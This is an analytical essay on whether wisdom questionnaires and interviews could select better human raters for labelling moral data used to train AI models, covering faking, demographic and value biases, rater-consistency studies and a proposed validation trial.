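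Written answers to several short letters looked like a good compromise when the main concern was how much people vary from one problem to the next, because they cost less than interviews that have to be transcribed. Glück has likewise suggested letting people write letters to the couples in video versions of the Berlin test. But unless somebody watches the applicants write, such answers now show little about who wrote them, because they could have come from a language model. The company could then end up choosing raters by the judgment of that model, which might be the company's own.

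Software meant to detect machine-written text offers limited help. As an invented example, suppose it catches 90% of machine-written answers and wrongly flags 5% of the others. If 300 of 1,000 applicants use a chatbot, the software will catch 270 of them and wrongly flag 35 of the applicants who didn't. It would also miss applicants who asked a chatbot for ideas and put them into their own words, though this is harder to call cheating because people may do the same at work.

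Chatbots have not made the questionnaires easier to fake, because people can already tell that a wise person would reject the statement "Ignorance is bliss".

### Defences and what they cost

The table gives the easiest way to raise each score and a defence that suits the test.

| Test | How an applicant could raise the score | Possible defence | Cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin wisdom paradigm | Prepare an outline from the criteria, or read out a chatbot's answer | Supervised interviews with unfamiliar problems | More than two hours' work per applicant; doesn't stop anyone from learning the criteria |
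| Ardelt's scale | Reject the unwise statements | Make people choose between equally flattering statements | Someone must build and validate what is really a new test |
| San Diego scale | Claim to be calm, helpful and decisive | Have people who know the applicant fill it in | Applicants will name their admirers |
| Situated Wise Reasoning Scale | Mark 5 throughout, or invent a conflict | Ask about the conflict in an interview | Takes staff time, intrudes on private life and can't confirm what the applicant was thinking |

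The questionnaires are the easiest tests to fake. Anyone can do it in a few minutes without preparation, and supervision doesn't help, because people can exaggerate just as easily with somebody watching. Psychologists have tried many other remedies, including warning people that the test can detect faking, timing their answers and using machine learning to find suspicious patterns. Röhner and colleagues cite evidence for and against several of these, and conclude that after more than a century of attempts researchers still can't detect or prevent faking with high accuracy.

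Forced choice is, in theory, the most promising of these methods for wisdom. An applicant might have to say whether staying calm under pressure or enjoying other people's views describes them better. They can't claim both, so general boasting doesn't help. But an applicant can still pick whichever seems more useful for the job, and someone who is both calm and open-minded has to deny one of their strengths. The answers show which quality is stronger within a person, but a company mainly wants to know how applicants compare with each other.

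A performance measure is easier to protect, because supervision at least ensures that applicants produce their own answers. Supervising 1,000 applicants would take the 2,250 hours estimated earlier. A company could save much of this time by letting everyone take a short written version at home and inviting only the better scorers to a supervised interview.

This works only if the company invites more people to interview than it needs. If it wants 200 people and invites only the top 200, applicants who used a chatbot will take many of the places. The interviews may expose them, but the honest applicants they displaced will already have been rejected. Suppose again that 300 applicants cheat and that the company wants to interview the best fifth of the 700 who don't, or 140 people. If it invites the top 440, all 140 will get an interview even if every cheat does too. Those interviews take 990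 hours, less than half the time needed to interview everyone. Cheats who have also studied the five criteria may still do well in the interviews.

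## Who would pass a wisdom screen

Wisdom scores correlate with personality, education, age and mood, so a wisdom screen would favour some kinds of people over others even if every applicant answered honestly and without coaching.

These correlations are easier to picture as chances of being hired. Suppose a company hires the top fifth of scorers. The table compares two applicants, one a standard deviation above average in some quality (84th in a line of 100 people ordered from lowest to highest) and the other a standard deviation below (16th in line). It assumes scores follow bell curves. The figures for the Berlin wisdom paradigm (BWP) and Ardelt's scale use correlations from the 2013 Austrian study by Glück and colleagues. Those for the San Diego scale (SD-WISE) come from two studies reviewed in *Looking Beyond Linear* (Glück, Weststrate and Scherpf, 2022). The last row is an estimate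 from the data in *Social class and wise reasoning about interpersonal conflicts* (Brienza and Grossmann, 2017).

| Test | Quality | Correlation | Chance of passing, one SD above average | Chance of passing, one SD below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BWP | Openness to experience | 0.37 | 30% | 10% |
| Ardelt's scale | Openness to experience | 0.59 | 38% | 4% |
| Ardelt's scale | Self-rated skill with one's own emotions | 0.63 | 39% | 3% |
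| Ardelt's scale | Abstract reasoning | 0.22 | 26% | 14% |
| Ardelt's scale | Age | −0.17 | 15% | 25% |
| SD-WISE | Happiness, first study | 0.13 | 24% | 16% |
| SD-WISE | Happiness, later study | 0.54 | 36% | 5% |
| SWIS | Social class | about −0.1 | 17% | 23% |

### The Berlin test: open, educated and used to talking

Openness to experience, a personality trait that includes curiosity about ideas, art and unfamiliar ways of life, was the best predictor of BWP scores in the Austrian data. People who said they were good at handling their own emotions or other people's also scored somewhat higher (0.28 and 0.27). Self-reported empathy for people in trouble was unrelated to the scores (−0.01). A company that used the BWP to choose raters would therefore get more curious people than if it hired at random, but not more compassionate ones.

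Earlier work by the Berlin group, including a 1997 study by Staudinger, Lopez and Baltes, linked high scores to openness, intelligence, creativity, life experience and thinking style. A thinking style is a preferred way of thinking, such as weighing up several options, rather than an ability. The Austrian study found no reliable link with abstract reasoning (0.10) or vocabulary (0.13). Glück and colleagues suggest that the difference may be because their student scorers graded less reliably. Even in other studies the link with intelligence is modest, so the Berlin test is not simply an intelligence test.

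Education matters more clearly. Austrians with more schooling gave better answers overall, and the difference was greatest for procedural knowledge and value relativism. They may understand life problems better, or they may just be more used to discussing hypothetical cases and mentioning opposing views.

Clinical psychologists would do very well. They averaged 3.8 in the Berlin studies, against 2.62 for the Austrian comparison group. If both groups' scores were equally spread out, a cut-off of 3.5 would admit about 62% of clinical psychologists and 19% of the public. The averages don't show whether the work makes people wiser, attracts wiser people or gives them practice at tasks very like the test. A company that mainly wanted therapists could advertise for them and avoid paying for the test.

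The Berlin test would not select for cheerfulness. In one study that *Looking Beyond Linear* reviews, high scorers reported slightly fewer pleasant feelings than other people (−0.17) and slightly fewer unpleasant ones (−0.13), but felt interested and inspired more often (0.28).

### Ardelt's scale: open, composed and often younger

Openness and emotional skill predict scores on Ardelt's scale much better than they predict BWP scores. This is partly because people rate themselves on openness, emotional skill and Ardelt's scale, so someone with a high opinion of themselves can score well on all three. The questionnaires also overlap in content. Anyone who enjoys thinking about difficult ideas will reject several of Ardelt's cognitive statements and score high on openness.

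Older people do worse on the cognitive part, which correlated at −0.39 with age. Participants were 56 years old on average, with a standard deviation of 16 years. If the relationship is linear and a company accepts the top fifth on this part alone, about 41% of 30-year-olds would pass but only 10% of 70-year-olds. If it used the whole scale instead, the gap would be smaller, with 28% of 30-year-olds and 16% of 70-year-olds passing, because age had no reliable relationship with the other two parts.

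Glück and colleagues think the wisest people should be somewhat older than the rest, and they attribute younger people's higher scores to the way the tests measure wisdom. Rejecting a long list of negative statements may take the kind of quick reasoning that declines with age. Older Austrians also tend to have had less schooling, and better-educated people scored higher, again mainly on the cognitive part.

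Some older people may also agree with an "unwise" statement for a good reason. Ardelt's scale lowers the score of anyone who agrees that it is better not to know too much about things that can't be changed. A 25-year-old who agrees may be avoiding hard thoughts, but an 80-year-old with an incurable illness may agree after thinking for months and deciding not to ask for another scan.

The age pattern isn't the same everywhere. Leeman (2020), in *Investigating the Relationship Between Wisdom, Intelligence, Age, and Gender*, gave the 12-statement version to Australians aged 16 to 87. Average scores peaked in midlife, and the highest scorers were older and better educated than the rest. Scores correlated with crystallised intelligence (accumulated knowledge and vocabulary) at 0.34, at least as strongly as with another wisdom questionnaire. A company that switched from the full scale to this version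 could unintentionally end up with noticeably older raters.

### The San Diego scale: calm men, sociable women and the happy

Women and men get the same average score on the SD-WISE because their strengths on different parts cancel out. The table gives the averages that Treichler and colleagues found in San Diego.

| Part | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional regulation | 3.58 | 3.80 |
| Decisiveness | 3.61 | 3.83 |
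| Acceptance of diverse perspectives | 4.05 | 3.89 |
| Self-reflection | 3.85 | 3.73 |
| Social advising | 3.81 | 3.71 |
| Pro-social behaviours | 4.28 | 4.23 |

The differences are small, at most a third of a standard deviation, but they would matter if a company cared about one part more than the others. For example, a company that wanted quick decisions and required an average of 4 for decisiveness would pass roughly 40% of men and 32% of women. If it instead required a 4 for acceptance of diverse perspectives, it would pass about 43% of men and 54% of women.

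Treichler and colleagues report that men scored higher than women on the cognitive part of Ardelt's scale once the analysis adjusted for age, income, education and marital status. The unadjusted averages were higher for women (3.55) than for men (3.47). The unadjusted scores are the ones that would matter in hiring, unless an employer made similar adjustments. In the Austrian study, neither Ardelt's scale nor the BWP showed a reliable sex difference.

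It is much less clear how far the San Diego scale favours happy people, because the two studies in the first table had different results. The scale's correlation with symptoms of depression also differed. It was −0.08 in the first study, which could have been due to chance, and −0.49 in the later one. The later study's participants were Mechanical Turk workers, who are more like the people a company would recruit. If the later figures are right, the screen would turn away nearly everyone who is fairly unhappy. Many of them would have depression, and employers in many countries are not allowed to reject people for that reason.

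Scores on Ardelt's scale also tend to rise with happiness and life satisfaction, with correlations mostly between 0.3 and 0.5. Ardelt would not see this as a fault, because she thinks wise people keep their peace of mind even in hardship. Glück, Weststrate and Scherpf partly agree. They gave four wisdom tests and three measures of well-being to 155 Austrians and found few people who were high in wisdom but low in well-being, though many were high in well-being without being especially wise. On this evidence, a company that rejected very unhappy applicants would lose few wise ones, but choosing the happiest would do little to find them. The evidence is limited, however, because few participants scored very high on the open-ended tests. The company would also still be rejecting people for being unhappy.

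### Wise reasoning and social class

Unlike most tests of ability, tests of wise reasoning about personal conflicts may not favour people with more money and education. Brienza and Grossmann found that, among 2,145 Mechanical Turk workers across the United States, those with higher incomes and more education reported less wise reasoning on the SWIS. They suggest that people with few resources depend more on those around them and manage more uncertainty, so they get more practice at seeing other people's side of a quarrel.

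Among individuals, the study's test statistic (*t* = −4.9) implies a correlation of only about −0.1 between social class and wise reasoning. As the first table shows, that would give working-class applicants a slight advantage. The correlation between state averages is stronger (−0.39) because averaging removes most of the differences between individuals.

People also reported wiser reasoning when the other person in the quarrel had higher status than they did. An applicant who recalls an argument with their boss would therefore tend to outscore one who recalls an argument with their assistant.

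All this relies on self-reports, so Brienza and Grossmann also looked at 199 adults in Michigan who had discussed letters to "Dear Abby" and invented conflicts between groups in an unfamiliar country. Scorers did not know the speakers' background. On the letters, people who had not attended college scored almost half a standard deviation higher than those who had, though the estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.82). On the group conflicts, education made no difference.

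The result for the letters also compares people of equal measured ability, which a company would not do. Vocabulary and general knowledge raised wise reasoning scores, and people without college scored 1.4 standard deviations lower on these two measures than people with postgraduate degrees. By the study's estimates, a gap that size would lower their wise reasoning scores by about half a standard deviation, which roughly cancels the advantage they have at equal ability. So a company that graded answers to such letters would probably hire people with and without degrees at similar rates. That would still be unusual for a hiring test, and useful to a company whose raters are mostly graduates.

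### The values behind the scores

Jörg Haider, the right-wing governor of Carinthia, died in a car crash in 2008, shortly before the Austrian study began. When the researchers asked the public to name wise people, some callers named people who had been close to Haider. The researchers would never have called these people wise, and they began to wonder whether their idea of wisdom reflected their own politics.

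*Wisdom and value orientations* (Glück, Gussnig and Schrottenbacher, 2019) reports four studies of this question. In three of them, people filled in a survey of values for themselves and then as they thought a wise person would. Left-wing and right-wing participants differed a good deal in their own values, but largely agreed that a wise person would care about others and value the freedom to direct their own life. In the largest of these studies, both sides also put concern for people outside one's own group among a wise person's top three values. Right-wing participants imagined a wise person who cared more about security, power and achievement than left-wing participants did. People on both sides tended to think a wise person would be more attached to tradition than they were themselves.

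The remaining study compared the 2013 participants' values with their wisdom scores. People tended to score lower on Ardelt's scale if they valued power (−0.36), security (−0.34) or conformity (−0.25), and higher if they valued self-direction (0.33), the welfare of those close to them (0.26) or of people in general (0.24). None of the ten values correlated reliably with BWP scores once the researchers allowed for the number of comparisons.

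A screen using Ardelt's scale would therefore probably pass fewer conservatives, since right-wing participants in the largest study cared more about security and conformity and less about people in general. This is an inference, because the scale's scores were correlated with values, not with politics. The effect may also be small. In that study, right-wing views correlated at about 0.40 with valuing security, which correlated at −0.34 with scores on Ardelt's scale. If security were the only link, right-wing views and scores on the scale would correlate at about −0.13 (0.40 × −0.34).

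### Would people with firm convictions fail?

The best evidence is mixed. The survey's tradition scale, which is mostly about humility and devoutness, did not correlate reliably with any of six wisdom measures. That suggests that being religious would not in itself make someone fail. But one item on the scale, about respect for "time-honored customs", correlated at −0.29 with the BWP and −0.16 with Ardelt's scale. If the BWP correlation is right and the top fifth pass, someone who values such customs highly (one standard deviation above average) has a 12% chance of passing the BWP, compared with 28% for someone one standard deviation below average. The researchers picked out this item after seeing the results, and fewer than 100 people had BWP scores, so the true correlation could easily be weaker.

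A later study by the same researchers measured following a tradition separately from respecting other people's traditions. It used the Brief Wisdom Screening Scale, the short questionnaire made from three others. Scores were almost uncorrelated with following one's religion and doing things in traditional ways (−0.06), but rose with respect for other people's faiths and customs (0.22). All of these participants lived in German-speaking countries, and believers elsewhere may answer differently.

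None of these surveys measured how firmly people held their moral views or whether they thought those views applied to everyone, so we have to infer both from the scoring rules.

In the BWP, the risk comes from the value relativism criterion, which rewards accepting that values differ. Two equally devout Catholics might answer the problem about the suicidal friend differently. One says she would tell him that suicide is a sin and that he must see a priest. The other says she believes life is a gift from God, but he may not, so she would ask what has kept him going until now. Scorers would grade the second answer much higher for value relativism, though both women think suicide is wrong. So a believer can pass if she is willing to advise people according to their own values. If she thinks that withholding the truth as she sees it would betray her friend, she can't give the higher-scoring answer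 without going against her conscience.

People lose points on Ardelt's scale for agreeing that almost everyone is either honest or crooked. That is a belief about people, not about right and wrong. Someone can think that lying is always wrong and also that nearly everybody lies sometimes. Strongly agreeing with the statement instead of strongly disagreeing lowers the total by 4 points, or 0.10 when averaged over the 39 statements, so this one answer would rarely decide whether a person passed. But a person who tends to see things in black and white would lose points on several statements.

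Conviction lowers a person's score more on the SWIS, because humility is one of its five facets. A nurse who reported a colleague for stealing painkillers, and never doubted that she was right, might mark the four humility statements 1 instead of 4. If the company weights the facets equally, her score would drop by 0.6 points on a five-point scale. She could avoid this by recalling a different conflict, such as a quarrel about the staff rota.

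The 28-item San Diego scale favours believers because it adds statements on spirituality. Giving the most spiritual answers rather than the least spiritual ones raises the total by 0.57 points, which is more than a standard deviation on the original 24 statements (about 0.44). Jeste and colleagues also found that women and older people scored higher for spirituality, which would tilt the longer test toward them. The test also favours some religions over others. Agreeing that "There is no existence of the soul after death" (Thomas and colleagues' wording) lowers the score, but many devout Buddhists believe there is no permanent soul.

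A firmly religious applicant might therefore fail the Berlin test and pass the 28-item San Diego scale, while a firm atheist might do the reverse. A company could change the religious make-up of its raters by switching tests, and it would not notice unless it compared pass rates by religion.

### Passing one test and failing another

If scores are bell-shaped and applicants answer as the Austrian volunteers did, only about 31% of the people in the top fifth on Ardelt's scale would also be in the top fifth on the BWP, compared with 20% by chance. People in the top fifth on Ardelt's scale average 1.40 standard deviations above the mean on it. But because the two tests correlate at only 0.25, the same people would be expected to average just 0.35 standard deviations above the mean on the BWP, well below the 0.84 needed to reach its top fifth.

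Those who pass both tests would mostly be open to experience. If openness were the only thing the tests shared, their correlation would be 0.59 × 0.37, or 0.22, close to the observed 0.25. A questionnaire about openness alone would pick about 49% of the people who pass Ardelt's scale, more than the Berlin test does, and it takes only a few minutes. Openness may well be part of wisdom, so this doesn't show that the tests fail to measure wisdom. The links with openness are weaker in the meta-analysis by Dong and colleagues, so openness may explain less of the overlap elsewhere.

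### How many wise people would get through

A screen can also be judged by how many of the people it admits resemble wisdom nominees. On Ardelt's scale, nominees averaged 3.82 (standard deviation 0.41) and the control group averaged 3.60 (standard deviation 0.39). If each group's scores follow a bell curve, a cut-off of 4.0 would admit 33% of nominees and 15% of controls.

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 applicants resemble the nominees and the other 950 resemble the controls. The 5% is an assumption, since nobody knows how common people like the nominees are. The table shows who would pass at four cut-offs.

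| Cut-off | Nominee-like people accepted | Others accepted | Nominee-like share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8 | 26 | 289 | 8% |
| 4.0 | 17 | 145 | 10% |
| 4.2 | 9 | 59 | 13% |
| 4.4 | 4 | 19 | 17% |

With a cut-off of 4.0, only about one in ten of the people accepted would resemble a nominee. This is twice the share among applicants, but the company would have rejected two-thirds of the applicants who resemble nominees. A stricter cut-off raises the share slowly and rejects most of the remaining third. The figures for 4.4 are the least certain, because they depend on the extreme scores in a group of only 47 nominees.

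Some of the other nine in ten may also be wise, because some wise people never get nominated and the control group was probably more reflective than most. If ordinary applicants would score lower than the controls did, fewer of them would pass, and nominee-like people would make up a larger share of those who pass. Exaggeration would probably reduce that share, because ordinary applicants have more room to raise their scores.

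The share of admitted applicants who resemble nominees depends more on who applies than on the cut-off. If 200 of the 1,000 applicants resembled nominees, a cut-off of 4.0 would admit 66 of them and 122 others, so 35% of those admitted would resemble nominees. A company might therefore gain more by recruiting where thoughtful people are common, for example among hospice volunteers or experienced mediators, than by raising the cut-off.

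## Would high scorers give better moral labels?

A wisdom screen is worth having only if the people who pass it give better moral labels than those who fail it. What makes a label better depends on why the company asks raters at all. Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters: extending the designers' own judgments, providing evidence, and exercising authority on behalf of the public.

Suppose a woman's mother has dementia and asks every morning where her husband is, though he died last year. The woman asks a chatbot how to respond. Answer A tells her to be honest each time. Answer B suggests asking her mother what she misses about him and talking about that. A rater has to decide which answer is better.

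### What a good label is in each role

In the extension role, a rater should pick the answer the designers would pick, and the designers can overrule the rater whenever they disagree. OpenAI and Meta mostly selected raters for this role, by comparing candidates' labels with their own. The raters for *SocialArena* (2026), a test of AI models' social intelligence, also worked from the researchers' written rules, including a rule against accepting illegal behavior that serves personal interests. If a rater's pass rate in quality checks fell below 75% for a batch, the researchers discarded that rater's labels for it and gave the rater more training.

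A wisdom test adds little when raters have to guess what the designers want. People who easily see others' points of view may be better at this, but a short trial measures that ability directly. The exception is a company whose designers want to know what is actually harmful, even if the answer differs from their own views. Coyne argues that such a company should choose raters who are good at recognising harm, in effect using their judgements as evidence of what is harmful.

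In the evidence role, raters tell the designers something the designers don't already know, which may be a fact, such as whether Answer A would make the mother grieve again each morning. For difficult values or situations, Coyne recommends giving priority to people with the relevant expertise or judgment, and perhaps excluding everyone else. A wisdom screen fits this purpose well.

Raters can also provide evidence of what their community thinks, for example whether most people would find Answer B dishonest. A company that wants to know this needs a representative group, as in an opinion poll, whose members need no special qualifications. Coyne allows that some people may be unusually good at judging what their community thinks, but a company could find them by asking applicants to predict survey results.

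In the authority role, raters settle a question because of who they are, not because they are likely to be right. Coyne compares them to a small legislature. They have to be a random or representative selection of the public, and the company has to accept their decisions even when it disagrees. A wisdom screen would undermine their authority by replacing the public with a minority whose values are different. Among 356 adults surveyed by Glück and colleagues, scores on the Brief Wisdom Screening Scale correlated at 0.33 with concern for people in general and at −0.33 with conformity. If a company hired only the top fifth of scorers from such a group, its raters would average almost half a standard deviation above the group on concern for people in general and equally far below it on conformity.

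Raters can sometimes both provide evidence and exercise authority. Coyne cites the philosopher David Estlund's comparison with juries, whose verdicts people have reason to accept both because juries tend to find the truth and because courts pick the members at random. Screening out only the few lowest scorers would leave the group fairly representative but change the labels very little.

Many moral questions don't suit treating raters' answers as evidence of what is right. If reasonable people keep disagreeing and no independent standard settles the question, Coyne thinks the company has to rely on its own judgment or the public's. Whether it is wrong to steer a widow away from the truth may be such a question, but how much the truth would distress her is not. Coyne therefore recommends giving separate questions to different raters. A company could ask a screened group which answer would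 cause more distress, and a representative group whether avoiding the truth is acceptable.

### Why wiser raters might do better

The best argument for screening raters is that it might correct mistakes most of them share. Suppose three in four raters quickly reject Answer B because it looks like a lie. Adding more raters of the same kind would only make the company more confident in a hasty judgment. A rater who imagines the mother learning of the death every morning, as if for the first time, may judge the answer differently.

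Sternberg and Glück (2022), in *Wisdom, Morality, and Ethics*, describe wise people as thinking carefully about moral dilemmas and recognising their first impulses without necessarily following them. According to *Intelligence and Moral Development*, a research review, practical wisdom is more than a grasp of moral rules. A person has to notice what matters ethically in a situation and think of several ways to respond. Glück adds that strong moral grounding is necessary for wisdom but not sufficient.

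The work also suits these strengths, because raters judge strangers' problems, and people tend to reason more wisely about those than about their own. But all of this is about wise people, and most people who pass a realistic screen would not be especially wise.

### Why a screen might be pointless

The best argument against screening applicants with a wisdom test is that a company with a standard for good labels doesn't need one. It can give applicants 50 trial cases and hire the people who label them best. Without a standard, the company can't find out whether high scorers do better, which is a practical form of Swartwood's objection.

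A wisdom test could still be useful if it predicted better than a trial how raters handle unfamiliar cases. That seems unlikely, since people's scores on one life problem are a poor guide to their scores on another. The test might be more useful if the trial cases leaked and applicants learned the answers, but applicants can prepare for wisdom tests too.

A screen could also remove people who know about particular harms. Coyne points to standpoint epistemology, the view that people often have to be in a certain social position to see how a decision will hurt others in that position. A rater who stutters may notice cruelty in a chatbot's joke about stuttering that a wiser rater who speaks fluently misses. If a company wants to catch many kinds of harm, variety among its raters may matter more than their average wisdom.

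### The nearest evidence

No published study appears to have tested whether people with high wisdom scores give better labels for training AI. The closest is *Individual differences in level of wisdom are associated with brain activation* (Thomas, Martin and colleagues, 2019), in which 39 adults completed the 24-item San Diego scale and then answered 21 dilemmas in a brain scanner. One was whether to push a stranger off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five workers. Others were not moral, such as whether to invest $1,000 in a fund that had performed badly for years.

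The researchers counted how often people chose the option with the best overall result. The table compares the higher- and lower-scoring halves of the group.

| Type of dilemma | Higher scorers | Lower scorers |
|---|---|---|
| Not moral | 99% | 88% |
| Moral, with direct harm to someone | 58% | 55% |
| Moral, with less direct harm | 74% | 66% |

Test scores had a statistically significant link only with nonmoral choices, where high scorers more often made the sensible choice when there was one. Even a clear difference in moral choices would not have shown whose were better, since thoughtful people disagree about the footbridge dilemma.

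The study could also easily have missed a real link, because a study of 39 people would fail to detect a correlation of 0.2 more than three times in four. Participants had about 12 seconds to answer once the question appeared, and Thomas and colleagues note that this time pressure may have affected the results. Many raters also work quickly, so the results may reflect ordinary labeling better than what high scorers could do with more time.

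Pasupathi and Staudinger (2001), in *Do advanced moral reasoners also use wisdom?*, examined how moral reasoning relates to the knowledge and judgment that the Berlin group calls wisdom. Even a strong relationship would be indirect evidence about who gives better labels, because tests of moral reasoning typically assess how people justify a verdict, not whether it is right.

Some researchers have collected detailed information about raters' personalities, but not their wisdom. For *MFTCXplain* (Trager, Vargas and colleagues, 2025), graduate students labeled the moral content of 3,000 tweets in four languages. They first filled in questionnaires on topics including moral foundations, political views, the Big Five personality traits and the "Dark Triad" of narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. Trager and colleagues call for research on how such traits affect labels. Their own data can't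 show this because they had only five raters, with just one for each language except Portuguese.

### Consistent raters and good raters

There is more evidence about consistency, which a company might hope to get from wiser raters. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) analysed two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms. One PRISM rater scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful requests to an AI are, one rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same help.

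The researchers calculated an inconsistency ratio for each PluriHarms rater, comparing how much the rater's scores varied among requests on the same topic with how much they varied among random sets of requests. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher, on average, than the other half. The researchers also simulated majority votes by groups of five raters, counting scores above 50 as harmful. Excluding the less consistent raters reversed the verdict for 18.6% of requests.

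So the choice of raters can matter a great deal, but this doesn't show that the consistent ones were right. A company that kept only them would get a stricter model, which might refuse more requests, both dangerous and innocent. Using only the less consistent half also changed the verdicts on 11 requests, compared with 17 for the more consistent half, so many ways of dividing the raters might flip some borderline cases.

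Under this ratio, real differences between requests also count as inconsistency. Suppose one rater gives 90 points to a request for a poison recipe and 10 to a question about which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. Another gives 90 to everything about toxic chemicals. The first rater is more discerning but looks less consistent, and a company that filtered by this ratio could remove the better rater.

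Ghafouri and colleagues also checked whether raters' traits predicted the ratio. For PluriHarms, they tested race, sex, LGBTQ identity, age, education, income, politics, the importance of religion, social media use, experience of toxicity and three psychological factors, which they identify only by number in their results table. The traits explained little or nothing in either dataset, and the researchers concluded that simple screening by such traits would not work.

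None of these traits is a wisdom score. A wisdom test might predict consistency better, but it would have little left to explain. Once the analysis accounted for the measured traits, stable differences between raters made up 0.008 of the remaining variance of 0.070, so even a perfect measure of character could explain only about 11% of the remaining variation. The rest came from differences between topics, from raters reacting differently to particular topics, and from chance. This limit does not apply to the quality of labels, since a rater can apply a bad rule consistently.

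Raters' judgment may also change with their working conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that sustained stress or distressing material gradually changes what raters prefer. If many raters' preferences shift in the same direction, averaging their labels won't remove the effect. So far this is a hypothesis with a plan for testing it. If it is right, a company that selects calm, thoughtful raters could lose much of the benefit by having them read abusive messages for eight hours a day.

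### How much a screen could gain

The gain from a screen depends on how closely test scores are related to label quality and on how selective the company is. If $r$ is the correlation between the two, $p$ is the share of applicants hired and $z$ is the cut-off in standard deviations above the average score, then

$$\text{gain} = r \times \frac{\varphi(z)}{p}$$

where $\varphi(z)$ is the height of the bell curve at the cut-off. The gain is in standard deviations of label quality. For the top fifth, the cut-off is 0.84 and the height is 0.28, so the fraction is 0.28 ÷ 0.20, or 1.40. The table shows the gain for several correlations.

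| Correlation with label quality | Hire the top half | Hire the top fifth | Hire the top twentieth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.41 |
| 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.62 |

Nobody knows which row is right. A correlation of 0.2 would be respectable, since wisdom tests correlate with one another at only 0.2 to 0.4. The true correlation could be lower or even negative, for example if high scorers think so hard about unlikely exceptions that they miss the obvious point.

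Suppose raters give a good label in 80% of cases on average, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points between raters. A gain of 0.28 standard deviations would raise the average for screened raters to 81.4%, or 14 more good labels per 1,000.

A company could get more than that by using more raters. If raters make their mistakes independently, a majority vote would be right in 89.6% of cases with three unscreened raters, 90.9% with three screened raters and 94.2% with five unscreened raters. But the company would pay for the extra labels on every case and test each rater only once, so a screen might still be cheaper for a very large dataset. Extra raters also help much less if they all make the same mistake, as with the hasty verdict on the mother with dementia. A screen would therefore have the greatest advantage where many raters share a mistake that high scorers avoid.

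A gain of 0.28 would also be smaller than the shift in raters' concern for people in general, which is almost half a standard deviation. Screening would therefore change the group's values more than it improved the group's labels.

### What a quick label leaves out

People score higher on open-ended wisdom tests when they explain what their judgment depends on and what they don't know. If raters only choose between two answers, their labels don't record any of that information.

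*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) reports that people who give a case the same moral label can have quite different reasons for it. Three raters judged each of 500 short moral cases, and raters gave the same verdict about 88% of the time. In some of the cases, raters who considered an act wrong also chose from ten reasons, such as harm, dishonesty or a broken promise. The researchers measured overlap as the number of reasons two raters shared, divided by the number that either of them chose. If one rater chose harm and disrespect and another chose harm and injustice, the overlap would be one third. The average overlap was 42% for everyday situations and about a quarter for excuses for not doing a duty.

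High agreement among raters also limits how much screening them for wisdom can improve the labels. Machidon and colleagues picked short, clear cases, and a wise rater has little room to improve on a verdict that almost everyone already reaches. Any gain would have to come mainly from harder cases, where a verdict alone also leaves out the most.

Many people don't mention the circumstances even when they explain a moral judgment. According to *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026), about 37% of written explanations referred to context or procedure, while 60% expressed a moral conviction. These figures are rough because a language model sorted the explanations, and it agreed only moderately with a human expert on both categories. They still suggest that a company could learn something from raters who reliably mention context, if it gave them space to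 write it down.

Ordinary labels also don't record how sure a rater is. Suppose one rater is 55% sure that Answer B is better and another is 99% sure. Both choose B, and the reward model learns the same thing from each. A company that selected raters for knowing the limits of their knowledge would then be discarding the information about how sure they were.

Graded labels solve part of the problem. Park and colleagues also asked whether the picture, the text or both had most influenced each mark from 1 to 5. But a 3 could mean that an act is neither good nor bad, that the rater is unsure, or that the verdict depends on a missing fact. A company could ask separately how confident the rater is and what fact would change the verdict. In the case of the mother with dementia, a rater might choose B and add "unless she asks outright whether he's dead". The designers could then split the case into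 two versions and collect labels for both.

Writing notes takes longer and might not require screened raters. If ordinary raters write notes as useful as high scorers' notes when a form asks for them, changing the form would be more worthwhile than using a wisdom test.

### How to test a wisdom screen

A company could measure the missing correlation between wisdom scores and label quality by testing 1,000 applicants, hiring all of them for a short paid trial, and keeping their scores sealed until the trial ends. Hiring everyone matters because a correlation shrinks when researchers study only people with similar scores. If the true correlation were 0.2, it would be about 0.1 among the top fifth of scorers, and a company that hired only them might wrongly conclude that the test was useless.

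All applicants would answer several life problems under supervision and fill in one of the wisdom questionnaires. They would also take short tests of openness and vocabulary, and label 50 trial cases. The researchers could then see whether wisdom scores predict anything that these simpler measures don't.

Each person would next label the same 300 cases. Twenty would repeat earlier ones, following Ghafouri and colleagues' advice to repeat 5% to 8% of cases, with at least 20 others in between. The set would also include 20 pairs of similar cases. In ten pairs, only the wording would differ, so a good rater should give both cases the same label. In the other ten, one important fact would change, such as whether the mother has asked outright if her husband is dead, and a good rater should notice the difference. These pairs would help show whether a rater who labels similar cases differently is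 being discerning or inconsistent, which the inconsistency ratio can't show.

At two minutes per case, each person would spend ten hours labeling. At $12 an hour, the rate Park and colleagues paid, the labeling would cost $120,000, not including the tests.

The researchers would compare the labels with several standards, because no single one defines a good label.

| Standard | How to set it | What a match would show |
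|---|---|---|
| Designers' labels | The designers label every case before the trial | The rater can extend the designers' judgment |
| Public opinion | A representative sample of the public labels the cases | The rater knows what the community thinks |
| Expert panel | People with relevant experience, such as dementia nurses and patients' relatives, discuss each case and vote | The rater recognises what experienced people consider harmful |
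| Known outcomes | The cases come from real life, and researchers ask those involved how things turned out | The rater can tell which advice helps |

The people who set these standards should not see the raters' wisdom scores or labels. The company also shouldn't use a wisdom test to choose the panel, since that could favour high scorers. None of these standards fits the authority role, in which raters don't have to match anyone. For that role, the company would check how far the high scorers' values and backgrounds differ from the public's.

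The four standards could give different results. If high scorers matched the panel and the known outcomes better than other people did, but not the designers' labels, a screen would be useful as a source of evidence. A company that checked raters only against its own answers would miss that benefit. If high scorers matched only the designers' labels better, the test might just be selecting people who resemble the designers.

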